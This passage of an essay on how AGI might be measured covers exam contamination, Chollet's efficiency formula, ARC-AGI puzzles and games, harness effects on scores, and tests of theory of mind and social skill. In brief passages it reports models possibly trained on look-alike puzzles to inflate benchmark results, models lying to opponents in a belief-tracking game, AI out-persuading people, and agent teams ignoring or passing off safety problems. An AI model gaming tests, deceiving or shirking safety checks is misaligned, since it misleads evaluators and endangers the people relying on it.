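These scores are hard to compare with human performance because the exam has no reference human. A specialist might answer a few questions in one field but none of the rest, so nobody could get near 68% alone. The exam is useful for comparing models with one another and for showing how far they have come since the fourth-grade science paper.

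Most exams also give the same mark to a student who leaves a question blank and one who invents an answer, though an employer would usually prefer the first. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* therefore includes another test of 3,000 questions that gives separate credit for answering correctly and for not making things up.

### Capacity and exposure

A pupil who memorises ten years of past papers may get the same history mark as one who read the textbook once, but their teacher would expect the second pupil to do better in a new subject. Language models have had far more exposure than either pupil, because developers train them on a large part of the public internet, including textbooks, lecture notes and discussions of old exams. If the training data also includes the test questions, the score may partly measure whether the model was trained on the answers. Researchers call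 this contamination, and it can happen without any intention to cheat, because people post questions online and developers collect pages in bulk.

Keeping questions secret reduces the problem. Artificial Analysis has moved 60% of its overall index, by weight, to tests with private questions or withheld answers, although HLE-Diamond isn't one of them. But most leading models run on their developers' computers, so an evaluator has to send even secret questions to the company whose model is being tested.

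Even when no test questions have leaked into the training data, an exam score depends on both how well a system learns and how much material it has had to learn from. A model that answers an organic chemistry question after training on thousands of chemistry texts may have learned much less efficiently than a person who answers it after one course, but the score alone doesn't measure the difference.

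One reply is that this matters little, because broad knowledge is itself a large part of competence. Patients want a doctor who knows what a rash might mean, and they usually don't care whether learning it took five years or fifteen. Clark and Etzioni expect any intelligent machine to have common sense and world knowledge, and to be able to acquire more. *A Definition of AGI* likewise gives general knowledge a tenth of its points.

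Knowledge also seems to support reasoning. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems could by then reliably automate tasks if their training data covered the subject well and the answers could be checked. It treats this dependence on knowledge as a flaw and says that human reasoning isn't tied to knowledge in the same way. That is probably too generous to humans, since a mechanic can reason about a strange engine noise far better than a philosopher can. But the mechanic can also learn a new kind of engine from a few examples, and an exam on existing engines would not show this ability.

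The reply therefore supports counting knowledge in a definition of AGI, but it gives little reason to rely on exams for everything else. An employer filling an established job may care mostly about what an applicant already knows, while the speed of learning matters more for a job that nobody has done before.

### Intelligence as efficient learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet proposed measuring that speed. He considers skill at a task a product of intelligence, and defines intelligence itself as how efficiently a system acquires skills. Chollet and colleagues therefore define AGI as a system that can efficiently learn new skills and solve problems it wasn't designed or trained to solve.

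His formula, in slightly simplified notation, is:

I = average over tasks of [ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E)]

- θ (theta) is the level of skill that the system has to reach on a task.
- ω (omega) is a weight for how much the evaluator values the task, which also puts tasks with different scoring scales on a common footing.
- C is a "curriculum", meaning one possible course of experience that brings the system to the required level. p(C) is the probability of that curriculum, and Σ adds up the results for all of them.
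- GD is generalisation difficulty, the share of the solution that a perfect learner could not have read off from the situations in training. It is zero if practice covers everything in the test.
- P stands for priors, the share of the solution that the system already had at the start.
- E is experience, the relevant new information that the system receives while learning, as a fraction of the length of the solution.

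Chollet measures the "solution" as the length of the shortest computer program that performs the task well enough. Suppose the task is an unfamiliar card game, and the shortest program that plays it well enough is 1,000 bits long. Systems A and B both start with 100 of those bits, perhaps including the idea that players take turns, so P is 0.1 for each. Both practise with the same range of hands, which leaves 600 bits unexplained, so GD is 0.6.

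System A reaches the standard after receiving 300 bits of relevant information, so its E is 0.3. System B keeps forgetting its lessons. The same information is new to it several times over, and it needs 900 bits, so its E is 0.9. With ω, θ and p(C) all equal to 1, the results are:

A: 0.6 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 1.5

B: 0.6 / (0.1 + 0.9) = 0.6

The two systems now play equally well and would get the same mark in an exam, but by Chollet's measure A is two and a half times as intelligent on this task. If a developer trained a third system on every hand that could appear in the test, as a student might memorise past papers, GD would be zero and so would the measure, however well the system played.

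The formula gives less credit for learning that builds on earlier learning. A woman who masters a new card game in ten minutes because she knows forty others has high priors, which lower her score. This makes sense if the aim is to isolate the capacity to learn, but less so as a description of what people want from a generally capable colleague, who is often useful because of what they have already learned.

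Nobody can calculate the formula exactly for a real system, because there is no general way to find the shortest program for a task and nobody knows how many relevant bits a language model has absorbed from its training data. The evaluator also has to choose the tasks and their weights, which raises the same difficulties as any other list of abilities. Chollet's practical alternative was a test meant to start everyone with about the same priors and very little experience, so that differences in scores mostly reflect differences in learning.

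### From coloured grids to unfamiliar games

The first version of that test, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles on grids of coloured squares. Each puzzle shows pairs of grids, usually about three, before and after some change. The test-taker has to find the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule. The puzzles require only knowledge that children usually have by age four, such as what an object is and how to count a few of them. Two people who tried the original private puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

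The puzzles were much harder for computers. The winner of a 2020 competition scored about 20% by searching through combinations of handwritten operations. Language models improved on almost everything else as they grew but stayed poor at these puzzles until late 2024, when developers trained models to reason at length before answering. In March 2025 the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet founded with Mike Knoop, released ARC-AGI-2, with puzzles that take people about five minutes instead of 30 seconds. In November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on the first version and 95.8% on the second.

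Chollet and colleagues suspect that training on similar puzzles accounts for some of this progress. In their tests, they give the model the grids as numbers, without mentioning ARC or colours. But Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, which matches ARC's colour code. A developer could benefit from such training without seeing the private puzzles. A model can invent millions of puzzles of the same type, solve them, check the solutions and train on the reasoning that worked, until the private puzzles contain little that is new to it. This lowers the generalisation difficulty in Chollet's formula. The researchers can't say whether any developer did this deliberately or how much it helped.

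ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with 135 small video games in March 2026. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the designers published only 25 of the games and made the private ones harder and deliberately different.

Each game begins with a picture, a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The system receives a short prompt to try to win the game, with no explanation of the controls or what counts as winning. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo its last move or select a cell. After each move, it receives a new picture and has to work out what changed and why. Nothing happens between its moves, so quick reactions don't help. The easy first level introduces a basic idea, which later levels combine with new ones. The designers avoided words, numbers, recognisable objects such as keys, and conventions such as green for "go".

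The score depends on how many actions the system needs compared with people:

score for a level = (human actions / system's actions)²

If people need 10 actions to finish a level and the system needs 20, the system scores 25% for that level. If it needs 100, it scores 1%. Beating the human number earns a small bonus. Later levels count more, so in a game with five levels the last is worth five times as much as the first. The total score is the average over all the games. Only moves in the game count as actions, so the system can think for any length of time without lowering its score.

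The human baseline for ARC-AGI-3 comes from members of the public who played at a test centre in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game, and for each level the designers took roughly the median number of actions among those who completed it. The baseline therefore represents a typical successful player, which is a higher standard than a typical person. Someone who finished every level but always needed one and a half times the baseline number of actions would score only 44%. A game could enter the test if at least two of the ten people finished it, so the foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means that some people solved each one. Probably few people could solve them all.

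At launch, the best score on the private games used for testing commercial models was 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6. Two newer models scored lower that spring, GPT-5.5 with 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 with 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes what went wrong in 160 of their games. The models often noticed what a key did, such as rotating an object, but did not work out why a player would use it. Their stored knowledge also misled them when they mistook new games for old ones such as Tetris and Breakout and wasted moves on the wrong rules. Opus 4.7 once completed a first level in 37 moves despite misunderstanding what a click did, then applied the same mistaken theory to the second level and never recovered.

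### GPT-6 Astra and the two harnesses

Scores rose quickly over the summer. GPT-5.6 reached 7.8% in early July, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% two weeks later. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for it, 62.7% and 99.9%. ARC Prize had run the model on the same games in two different harnesses.

ARC Prize's standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface. Between moves, the model keeps only the notes it writes down. The second harness, the Provider Adapter, uses memory features that OpenAI built for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the older parts of a long session to fit in the available space.

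Astra can also spend more or less effort on reasoning. The table shows its scores and the cost of each run to the nearest thousand dollars.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
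| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

Astra did better at the lowest setting with the adapter than at the highest setting without it. The adapter runs were also cheaper, presumably because the model didn't have to keep working out the same things.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* argues that the higher score belongs to an assembled system, whereas OpenAI sells a model. The technology news site adds that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the earlier model's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. The fair comparison is between 7.8% and Astra's 62.7% on that same harness. The site is clearly right about this, and 62.7% was still an enormous improvement. It is less clear that the adapter's score is uninformative about the model,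 since any developer can use the same features.

The answer depends on what a harness contributes. When *ARC-AGI-3* came out, the foundation excluded harnesses from its official results, with good reason. Researchers at Duke University had built one with three of the public games in mind. It raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of another game, but on a different game the model scored 0% with or without it. Some of the intelligence behind the 97.1% score presumably came from the people who designed the harness, and it didn't carry over to every new game.

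Nothing in ARC Prize's description of the Provider Adapter suggests that it contains advice about the games. It supplies memory, which the human players also had. The 99.9% is arguably the fairer figure for a comparison with people, and the 62.7% measures how well Astra can play with a handicap that few people could cope with. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games even in the standard harness. That requirement is sensible for comparing companies' models on equal terms, but odd for a general intelligence. The foundation now publishes both results.

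Other harnesses go further. PRO-LONG let Astra write and run its own programs, and for a maze game with guards Astra built separate tools for finding a route, fighting and predicting the patrols. The human players had neither a computer to program nor a scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats these results as the joint performance of the model and its tools. TNW reports that a harness built by Nvidia took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists an outside team's harness as scoring 100% on the public games in July 2026, before Astra came out. The public games are easier and anyone can study them, so ARC Prize doesn't accept scores on them as evidence of progress towards AGI.

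Several models have since caught up with Astra. ARC Prize lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 97.5% in October, followed in November by Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and GPT-6.2 at 100%. The list doesn't give the harness for each score, but its figure for GPT-6 is 99.95%, which is close to the adapter result and far from the standard one. The best score rose from 0.5% to 100% in about eight months.

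Less powerful models still do very badly on ARC-AGI-3. In October, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2 but 5.8% on ARC-AGI-3, and in November Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% and 2.6% on the same two tests. Skill at the grid puzzles doesn't guarantee skill at the games, which supports the designers' claim that the games test something new.

### How efficiently Astra learned

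With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model has worked out the rules, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines learned to finish the games.

This doesn't quite show that Astra is more intelligent than people by Chollet's measure. Counting actions roughly measures experience, the E in his formula, but doesn't measure priors, P. Astra has read about far more games than any person has played, and it could have needed fewer moves because it already knew more of the solution. The designers tried to make such knowledge useless, and in the spring it seems to have hurt models more than it helped them. Still, the designers can't measure how much prior knowledge Astra used.

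A developer could also generate thousands of games in the style of the 25 public ones and train a model on them, much as Chollet and colleagues suspect happened with the puzzles. The private games are different enough to make this less effective, but outsiders can't inspect OpenAI's training data to see whether it did this.

The score also doesn't include cost. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while the human players received about $13 per attempt before bonuses. By cost, the people were far more efficient, so the comparison depends heavily on which resource is measured. This doesn't contradict the claim that Astra learned from few moves.

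### Whether passing could be enough

No exam of existing knowledge could be a sufficient test of general intelligence, because a system might pass by having stored what it needed. A harder exam only increases the amount it has to store. Some reasoning questions are hard to answer from memory, but even a perfect score on those wouldn't show that the system could learn a job its training data didn't cover.

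ARC-AGI-3 deals with that weakness but has others. Its games have fixed rules, definite goals and a single narrow format, unlike much of ordinary life. An employee, for example, often has to decide what the goal should be, with incomplete information and rules that change halfway through. ARC Prize said at launch that saturating the test would not be "proof of achieving AGI", and after Astra's result it repeated that it was not claiming the model was AGI.

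The games are also short, with a median human attempt of 7.4 minutes, so a player has to remember the previous level but nothing from days earlier. *A Definition of AGI* gave GPT-5 no points for long-term memory storage, and a system with the same defect could in principle get full marks on ARC-AGI-3. It would not need to know any history or be able to read a contract, because the designers deliberately left out language and culture.

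Small specialised programs provide some evidence that this is a real possibility. In a 2025 preview competition with early versions of the games, the winning entry scored 12.6%, according to *ARC-AGI-3*. It was a fairly simple neural network that learned which moves would change the picture. No leading language model reached 1% at the full launch, although the games were different, so the scores aren't directly comparable. On the older puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, a network with only 7 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) scored 45%. Leading language models are many thousands of times larger. Each program did much better on a test of learning than its other abilities would suggest, though nobody would call either one generally intelligent and neither came close to a perfect score.

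Requiring both exams and games would be a considerable improvement on either alone, since exams test broad knowledge and the games test learning. Even then, a system would only have to show that it knows a lot and can learn something small, not that it can learn a large new subject. In 1996 the computer scientist Raj Reddy suggested having a machine read a textbook chapter and answer the questions at the end, which Clark and Etzioni also discuss. Using a whole book on a subject invented for the test would come closer to what high-school students do all year.

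Chollet suggested in December 2024 that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. Chollet and colleagues concluded in January 2026 that this had not yet happened. Developers can't train a model for this criterion in advance, because it isn't a fixed test and there can always be another task. Nobody can be sure that a system has met it either, because people who fail to find a suitable task may not have thought of it yet.

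In November 2026, researchers were still finding candidates for tasks that are easy for people but hard for AI. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collected 544 questions that people find simple, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single attempt, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to get all four questions right in a group of related ones. Much of that drop is to be expected, because a model that is right 97% of the time, with mistakes at random, will get four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time. Most of the wrong answers involved seeing, which fits the trouble that earlier models had with picture puzzles. Whether these tasks are still "hard for AI" depends on how many mistakes are acceptable, so even Chollet's criterion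 needs a pass mark.

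## Tests of social competence

School exams and the ARC-AGI-3 games test what a system can do alone. Neither tests social competence, which means understanding other people and acting well with them. Researchers have mostly tested one part of it, theory of mind, which means attributing beliefs and wishes to others.

### Part of intelligence or a separate trait

People use much of their intelligence to deal with one another. A pupil, for example, works out whether a teacher will believe an excuse. Most jobs involve customers, colleagues or a boss, and a programmer who can't find out what a client wants may write good code for a program the client doesn't need. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, calls theory of mind a pillar of common-sense reasoning. He thinks some machines will need it even if their minds aren't like ours, because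 they will have to deal with people. Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind include social cognition in their list of faculties. They expect a system with little social understanding to do badly in complicated dealings with people, but say researchers have yet to demonstrate this.

Intelligence doesn't obviously require social competence. A mathematician stranded alone on an island would have little use for social skills but would be no less intelligent. An alien from a solitary species might understand physics better than any human without understanding why people apologise.

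Brain research gives some support to the idea that social reasoning is a separate trait. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) describes decades of studies that link reasoning about minds to two regions of the human brain. One of them responds more to a story about someone's false belief than to a similar story about an out-of-date photograph. Social reasoning could therefore be a special human adaptation. But people also have specialised brain regions for vision, and definitions of AGI often include vision.

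The islander and the alien are good evidence that some kinds of intelligence don't require social competence. They don't show whether AGI requires it, because AGI usually means competence comparable to a human's, and the alien would also fail tests of human history and spelling. Someone who wants the term to mean a machine that can do people's jobs has a strong reason to count social competence, but the reason is much weaker if the term means a general capacity to solve problems.

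### Four points out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* gives theory of mind two points out of 100 and knowledge of culture another two. A system that failed both completely and got full marks on everything else would score 96%, which is short of AGI under the definition but above the 95% mark in Khoja's forecast. GPT-5 got both points for theory of mind and one of the two for culture, while GPT-4 got none. In one sample question, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary has picked it up in a supermarket and is walking to the cashier. The system has to say whether she is likely to know about the mould.

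Hendrycks and colleagues reply that their definition spreads interpersonal skills across several abilities. Understanding how others feel comes under common sense, and recognising emotions in faces comes under describing images. This correction is fair but changes the total only a little. Common sense is worth two points, and visual perception, which includes describing images, is worth four. A system that also lost all six points would still score 90%.

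Most of these tasks also require the system only to recognise something. One sample task is to list ways to get a reluctant child to go to school, but the system earns points for thinking of ideas quickly and does not have to try them on a child. The closest task to a social performance is holding a spoken conversation without long delays or too many interruptions, which counts towards the three points for voice.

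### False-belief stories

The best-known test of theory of mind is a story that psychologists wrote for children. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. The child has to say where Sally will look when she comes back. The correct answer is the basket, because Sally doesn't know that Anne moved the marble. Children begin to understand such stories at about age four.

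By early 2023, GPT-3.5 was solving false-belief tests about as well as nine-year-olds. Ullman then made small changes to the stories. In one original, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She can't see inside, so she should believe that it contains chocolate, and GPT-3.5 got this right. When Ullman made the bag transparent, the model still gave "chocolate" a probability of 95%. The figure was 98% when Sam couldn't read, and 87% when she had filled the bag and written the label herself.

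Ullman argues that one such failure can outweigh many successes. If a machine answers a hundred easy multiplication questions correctly but cannot work out 213 × 261, it has probably memorised answers rather than learned to multiply. This is a good argument if people find the altered stories trivial, but apparently they don't. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, gave alterations of this kind to 757 people, who failed half of them.

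Some of the failures may also have little to do with understanding minds. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) changed the transparent-container story a little at a time to find out where models went wrong. Often the models didn't infer that someone who sees a transparent container can tell what is in it. A model could lack this common sense about containers and still understand that people act on what they believe.

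Strachan and colleagues also gave models and people a wider set of tests, with 1,907 people taking part in the whole study. Each model took every test in 15 separate sessions, and about 50 people took each test. GPT-4 did better than people at recognising irony, understanding hints and explaining why characters in stories say things that aren't literally true. Both GPT-4 and people made almost no mistakes on the tests of false beliefs.

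GPT-4 did worse than people only on the faux pas test. In one story, Lisa visits Jill's new house and calls the curtains horrible, not knowing that Jill has just bought them. GPT-4 correctly answered that Jill would be hurt, but when asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, it tended to answer that the story didn't say. When the researchers instead asked whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or didn't know, GPT-4 got every story right. It had apparently understood the stories but was too cautious to commit to an answer. Meta's LLaMA2 scored almost perfectly on the original question, but further tests suggested that it tended to answer that the speaker didn't know, which was the right answer in every story.

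More recent models do better on altered stories. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) wrote new stories based on Ullman's changes, so that models could not have seen them in training. The stories had seven kinds of alteration, with two questions on each. Claude answered every question on five of the seven kinds correctly when it could reason first. Without reasoning, it got only half the available marks across all seven kinds.

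Nearly every model failed the other two kinds, including GPT-5, which got partial credit on one. In one story, someone leaves a flower on top of a chest, and while they are at school another person moves it to the top of a suitcase. Anyone who comes back into the room can see where it is. De Haan and colleagues suspect the models fail because they can't picture the scene. The researchers didn't give the new stories to people, which would have been useful given what Strachan and colleagues found.

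### How models solve the stories

A model could in principle pass a false-belief test by recognising a famous plot, and some models do write in their reasoning that the test is a classic one. But there is evidence that models keep track of beliefs. The book *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment on two small models whose internal activity seemed to represent a character's belief separately from what the reader knew. Altering that activity changed the models' answers, even on types of theory-of-mind task that the researchers hadn't used to find it.

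Sahin and colleagues looked more closely at the mechanism, mainly in the open model Qwen2.5-14B. They gave it pairs of nearly identical stories, copied the output of one small component from the first story into the second, and measured how far the answer shifted. After doing this for all 1,920 components of that type, they found one group that responds when a belief no longer matches the world and another, later in the model, that retrieves the answer.

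The researchers then replaced the belief with a photograph taken before the object moved and, separately, with a computer program's copy of a list, which keeps its old contents after someone changes the original. Largely the same components produced the answers in all three cases. Adding the internal signal from the photograph stories to the belief stories changed the answers slightly more than adding the signal from the belief stories themselves.

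The model therefore seems to treat Sally's belief much as it treats any out-of-date record. This makes the false-belief test a weaker test of social competence, because a system could pass it with an ability that programmers also use to find bugs. The finding also weakens the case that social reasoning is a separate trait in machines, even if it is one in people. Sahin and colleagues leave open the possibility that models also have mechanisms used only for beliefs, and the models they studied are much smaller than the leading ones.

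### Acting on other people's beliefs

*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) turned stories like Sally's into a game that tests whether a player can act on what others know. Characters walk in and out of a room while others move objects between containers. At the end, one character has to say what is in a particular container, and a correct answer earns a point for that character's team. The player can pass without losing points, or give up half a point to ask someone for information or tell someone something. If a teammate was out of the room when an object moved, the player should tell them, but if the teammate saw it move, telling them loses half a point for no benefit.

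Ackerman tested 28 models on 26 situations, ten times each. He recruited only ten people for comparison, through online channels about AI safety, and suspected they were sharper than average, so he used them mainly to check that the game was playable. When models had to act without reasoning first, those older than GPT-5 did no better than chance, while the newest matched the people at keeping track of what others knew. No model in this condition could reliably tell when it had itself missed something by leaving the room, but several recent ones could once they were allowed to reason in writing.

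Without that reasoning, the models also tended to tell people things unnecessarily, even when an opponent had to answer. When they could reason, they held back more often, and they sometimes gave up half a point to lie to an opponent. This is good play in the game, but it is less clear that an employer would welcome it.

*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested people and language models with two games in which the opponent adapts. In each of the first game's 150 rounds, an employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employer was a program that anticipated how the player would react to its earlier choices. GPT-5 earned about as much as the 67 people who played. GPT-4.1 earned 18.5 points a round, well below the human average, but when the researchers told it to predict the employer's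 choice before making its own, it earned 27.8 and caught up with people. GPT-4.1 could evidently think about its opponent but didn't unless asked.

The second game was rock-paper-scissors against three increasingly sophisticated opponents, and GPT-5 did better than a group of 184 people. However, the people had only three seconds for each choice, while GPT-5 had no time limit. The people also believed they were playing another person. Both games reward outwitting an opponent, which is only a small part of getting on with people.

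### Questions about feelings and awkward situations

In emotional-intelligence tests, test takers read about a situation and judge what someone in it probably feels, or what would help. In situational-judgement tests, which some employers use in hiring, they read about a problem, such as a colleague taking credit for shared work, and choose the best response. Models do well on such questions. *Can large language models reproduce humans’ perspective-dependent judgements of gratitude?* reports an earlier study in which six models averaged 81% on five emotional-intelligence tests, compared with 56% for people. The human figure came from the studies that validated the tests, so the models and the people didn't take them under the same conditions.

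Qi, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *NICE*, tested models and people on the same questions. Each of the 137 items describes a social situation and three possible responses, which the test-taker ranks from best to worst. Only a perfect ranking counts, so guessing would score about 17%. Five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, averaged 75.1%, while 14 Chinese adults with at least an undergraduate education averaged 70.4%. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest score, 78.8%.

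This test treats the experts' ranking as correct, so a person who disagrees loses a mark even if the response would have worked well with that person's own friends. Models may have scored higher partly because they were trained on a great deal of expert advice. Fourteen people are also too few to tell us much about adults in general. Both groups scored lowest on communication, which includes long conversations, body language and timing.

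In a video test, a model has to pick out what matters in a scene, which a written description would already have done. In *SocialReasonBench* (2026), models answered questions about videos of social situations. They were better at recognising intentions and emotions than at working out hidden social facts or what would have happened if someone had acted differently.

*Why We Need a New Framework for Emotional Intelligence in AI* (2025) makes a more basic criticism. In one popular test, the test-taker reads 42 short stories and says which emotion the character most likely feels. The test doesn't measure whether the test-taker could do anything helpful about that emotion. In other questionnaires, people describe their own feelings and habits, and it is unclear what a model's answers would mean.

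In *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested nine models' knowledge with questions about emotions and social situations, and their practical skill by having them reply to people describing personal troubles. They compared the replies in pairs and converted the wins and losses into Elo ratings, a chess measure in which a higher number means more wins. The table shows the English results.

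| Model | Correct answers | Rating in conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57% | 1041 |
| GPT-5 | 54% | 949 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53% | 1079 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 50% | 1080 |
| Grok 4 | 47% | 1089 |
| Kimi K2 | 47% | 1263 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 44% | 1164 |
| GLM-4.5 | 44% | 1150 |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 891 |

If the questions and the conversations measured the same ability, models that did well on one would usually do well on the other. The correlation between the two columns is about −0.1, and for the Chinese versions it is about −0.25. With only nine models, neither figure is clearly different from zero. A psychologist who found this in people would probably conclude that the two tests measure different things.

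One of the Chinese conversations suggests why. A woman cooks a candlelit anniversary dinner, and her husband comes home late without a gift, although he had remembered the birthday of a colleague's wife. Doubao replied that he could remember a colleague's occasion and still forget the day that mattered most to her. GPT-5 briefly acknowledged her feelings, then offered communication frameworks and a list of options.

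Most people would prefer Doubao's reply at the time, but it is harder to say which reply would help more after a few weeks. A friend who always agrees that the husband behaved badly is pleasant to talk to but may be bad for the marriage. GPT-5 had the second-highest English rating for helping people manage their emotions, although it was second-lowest overall. The ratings measure how good a reply looks, since nobody checked how the marriage was going later.

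### Role-play and the Turing test

Role-play tests require a system to keep a conversation going and use it to achieve a goal. In Sotopia, which Zhou and colleagues published in 2024, two characters talk to each other, each with a private goal that may conflict with the other's. For example, one might want to borrow money and the other to refuse without ending the friendship. A language model then grades each character on whether it achieved its goal and on how it handled the relationship, secrets and social rules. In a set of especially hard scenarios, GPT-4 achieved its goals less often than people did. GPT-4 came out in 2023, so this result is weak evidence about current models.

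Qi and colleagues object that open-ended conversations mix many abilities, so researchers can't tell from a bad result what went wrong. That is a disadvantage for anyone trying to improve a model, but it matters less for deciding whether the model is socially competent, since actual conversations mix the abilities too. Using a language model as the grader is a more serious problem, because it may approve of a tactful reply that a person would find insincere.

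Jones and Bergen ran a version of the Turing test in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Each human judge exchanged text messages with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then decided which was the person. Judges picked GPT-4.5 73% of the time, much more often than they picked the actual human. They picked LLaMA 3.1 56% of the time. They picked ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, 23% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-4o at 21%.

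GPT-4.5 had instructions to play a shy young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Without them, its score fell to 36%, which changed a clear pass into a clear failure. The instructions are a test condition, like a harness.

They also show how different passing for human is from dealing well with humans. GPT-4.5 did better when it acted like a slightly awkward teenager than when it behaved as a polite and knowledgeable assistant, though most people would rather have the assistant at work. The test can therefore penalise socially competent behaviour for being unlike a person's. It is also not a sufficient test, because five minutes of small talk is too short to show whether a system breaks promises or holds grudges.

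### Whether persuading people counts

Burnell and colleagues list persuasion, cooperation, negotiation and deception among the social skills in their appendix. AI systems are already well ahead of most people in at least one of these skills, persuasion. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

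The donations are stronger evidence of persuasion than any questionnaire, since people gave their own money. To persuade a stranger, a speaker normally has to notice what that person cares about and what is holding them back. Debate champions and canvassers are also a much higher standard than the well-educated adult or high-school graduate used in most definitions of AGI.

Persuading people does not require understanding them. A poster can raise money even though it shows every reader the same message. A machine could also win arguments because it has more facts available than any debater and never gets tired or annoyed. These advantages come from knowledge and patience more than from social competence. To measure social competence separately, researchers could give the human persuaders the same facts, or test whether the machine still persuades better than they do when it has to use the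 same arguments for everyone.

Persuasion is reasonable evidence of one social skill, but a poor substitute for a test of social competence as a whole. Someone who talks every friend into lending him money is very persuasive, but will soon lose some of those friends. Burnell and colleagues partly recognise this problem, noting that persuasion and deception could count as harmful capabilities. Their broader definition of social skills includes acting according to social norms, which deception often violates. Persuasiveness isn't necessary for social competence either, since many well-liked people aren't persuasive.

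### Working in teams

Teamwork is closer to what employers want, and machines seem to do less well at it. In *Aligning AI Teams* (November 2026), Srinivasan and colleagues examined why teams of AI agents can behave less safely than a single agent on software and consulting tasks. Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in a team checked less and were more likely to ignore a problem or pass it to someone else.

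Naming one agent as the safety lead helped, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification. Letting the agents talk in a group chat or criticise one another's work didn't reliably help.

People also leave problems to one another, and organisations also respond by putting somebody in charge. The failure therefore doesn't prove that machines lack human social competence, unless human teams do better on the same tasks. Still, an agent that can explain diffusion of responsibility in an exam and then takes part in it isn't using its knowledge, much like GPT-4.1 in the inspection game.

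### Weeks instead of minutes

Nearly all these tests finish within an hour, but much of social competence takes longer to demonstrate. A new employee has to remember who dislikes surprises, repair the damage after a tactless email, and become someone others trust with bad news, all of which takes more than one conversation. A good first impression can make this harder, because an employee who promises too much on the first day is more likely to disappoint people later.

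Behaving well over weeks also depends on abilities that don't look social, such as long-term memory. A system with GPT-5's full marks for theory of mind and its zero for long-term memory storage could work out why a colleague was upset, then raise the same subject a few days later because it had forgotten the conversation. A test lasting a few minutes would not detect this problem, and giving theory of mind more weight in the total score would not fix it.

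The School Learning scenario of Adams and colleagues comes closer to a suitable test, because it includes a survey of the agent's classmates. The examiners could repeat the survey each month and compare the answers with those about a new human pupil. A machine could become popular by doing everyone's homework, so the examiners would also need to know whether its classmates told it the truth, whether they came back to it after a disagreement, and whether they got on better or worse with one another when it was there.

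## Cultural competence and the choice of the human to compare with

Classmates in different countries would probably judge the agent by different rules, since a pupil who corrects the teacher can seem bright in one school and rude in another. Culture can also affect exams, even though their questions have right answers. Psychologists who gave simple tests abroad found that the right answer can depend on local custom and on whether a person has been to school.

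### How Kpelle farmers sorted objects

The best-known example comes from Liberia, where the psychologists Michael Cole, Joseph Glick and their colleagues worked with the Kpelle, many of them rice farmers. Greenfield (1997) describes one of their tasks in *You Can't Take It With You*. The researchers gave participants 20 objects and expected them to sort these into foods, tools, food containers and clothes. Instead, participants kept pairing objects that are used together, such as a potato and the knife that cuts it. According to Glick, they often explained that a wise man could only do it this way. When the researchers finally asked how a fool would do it, the participants made four neat groups of five.

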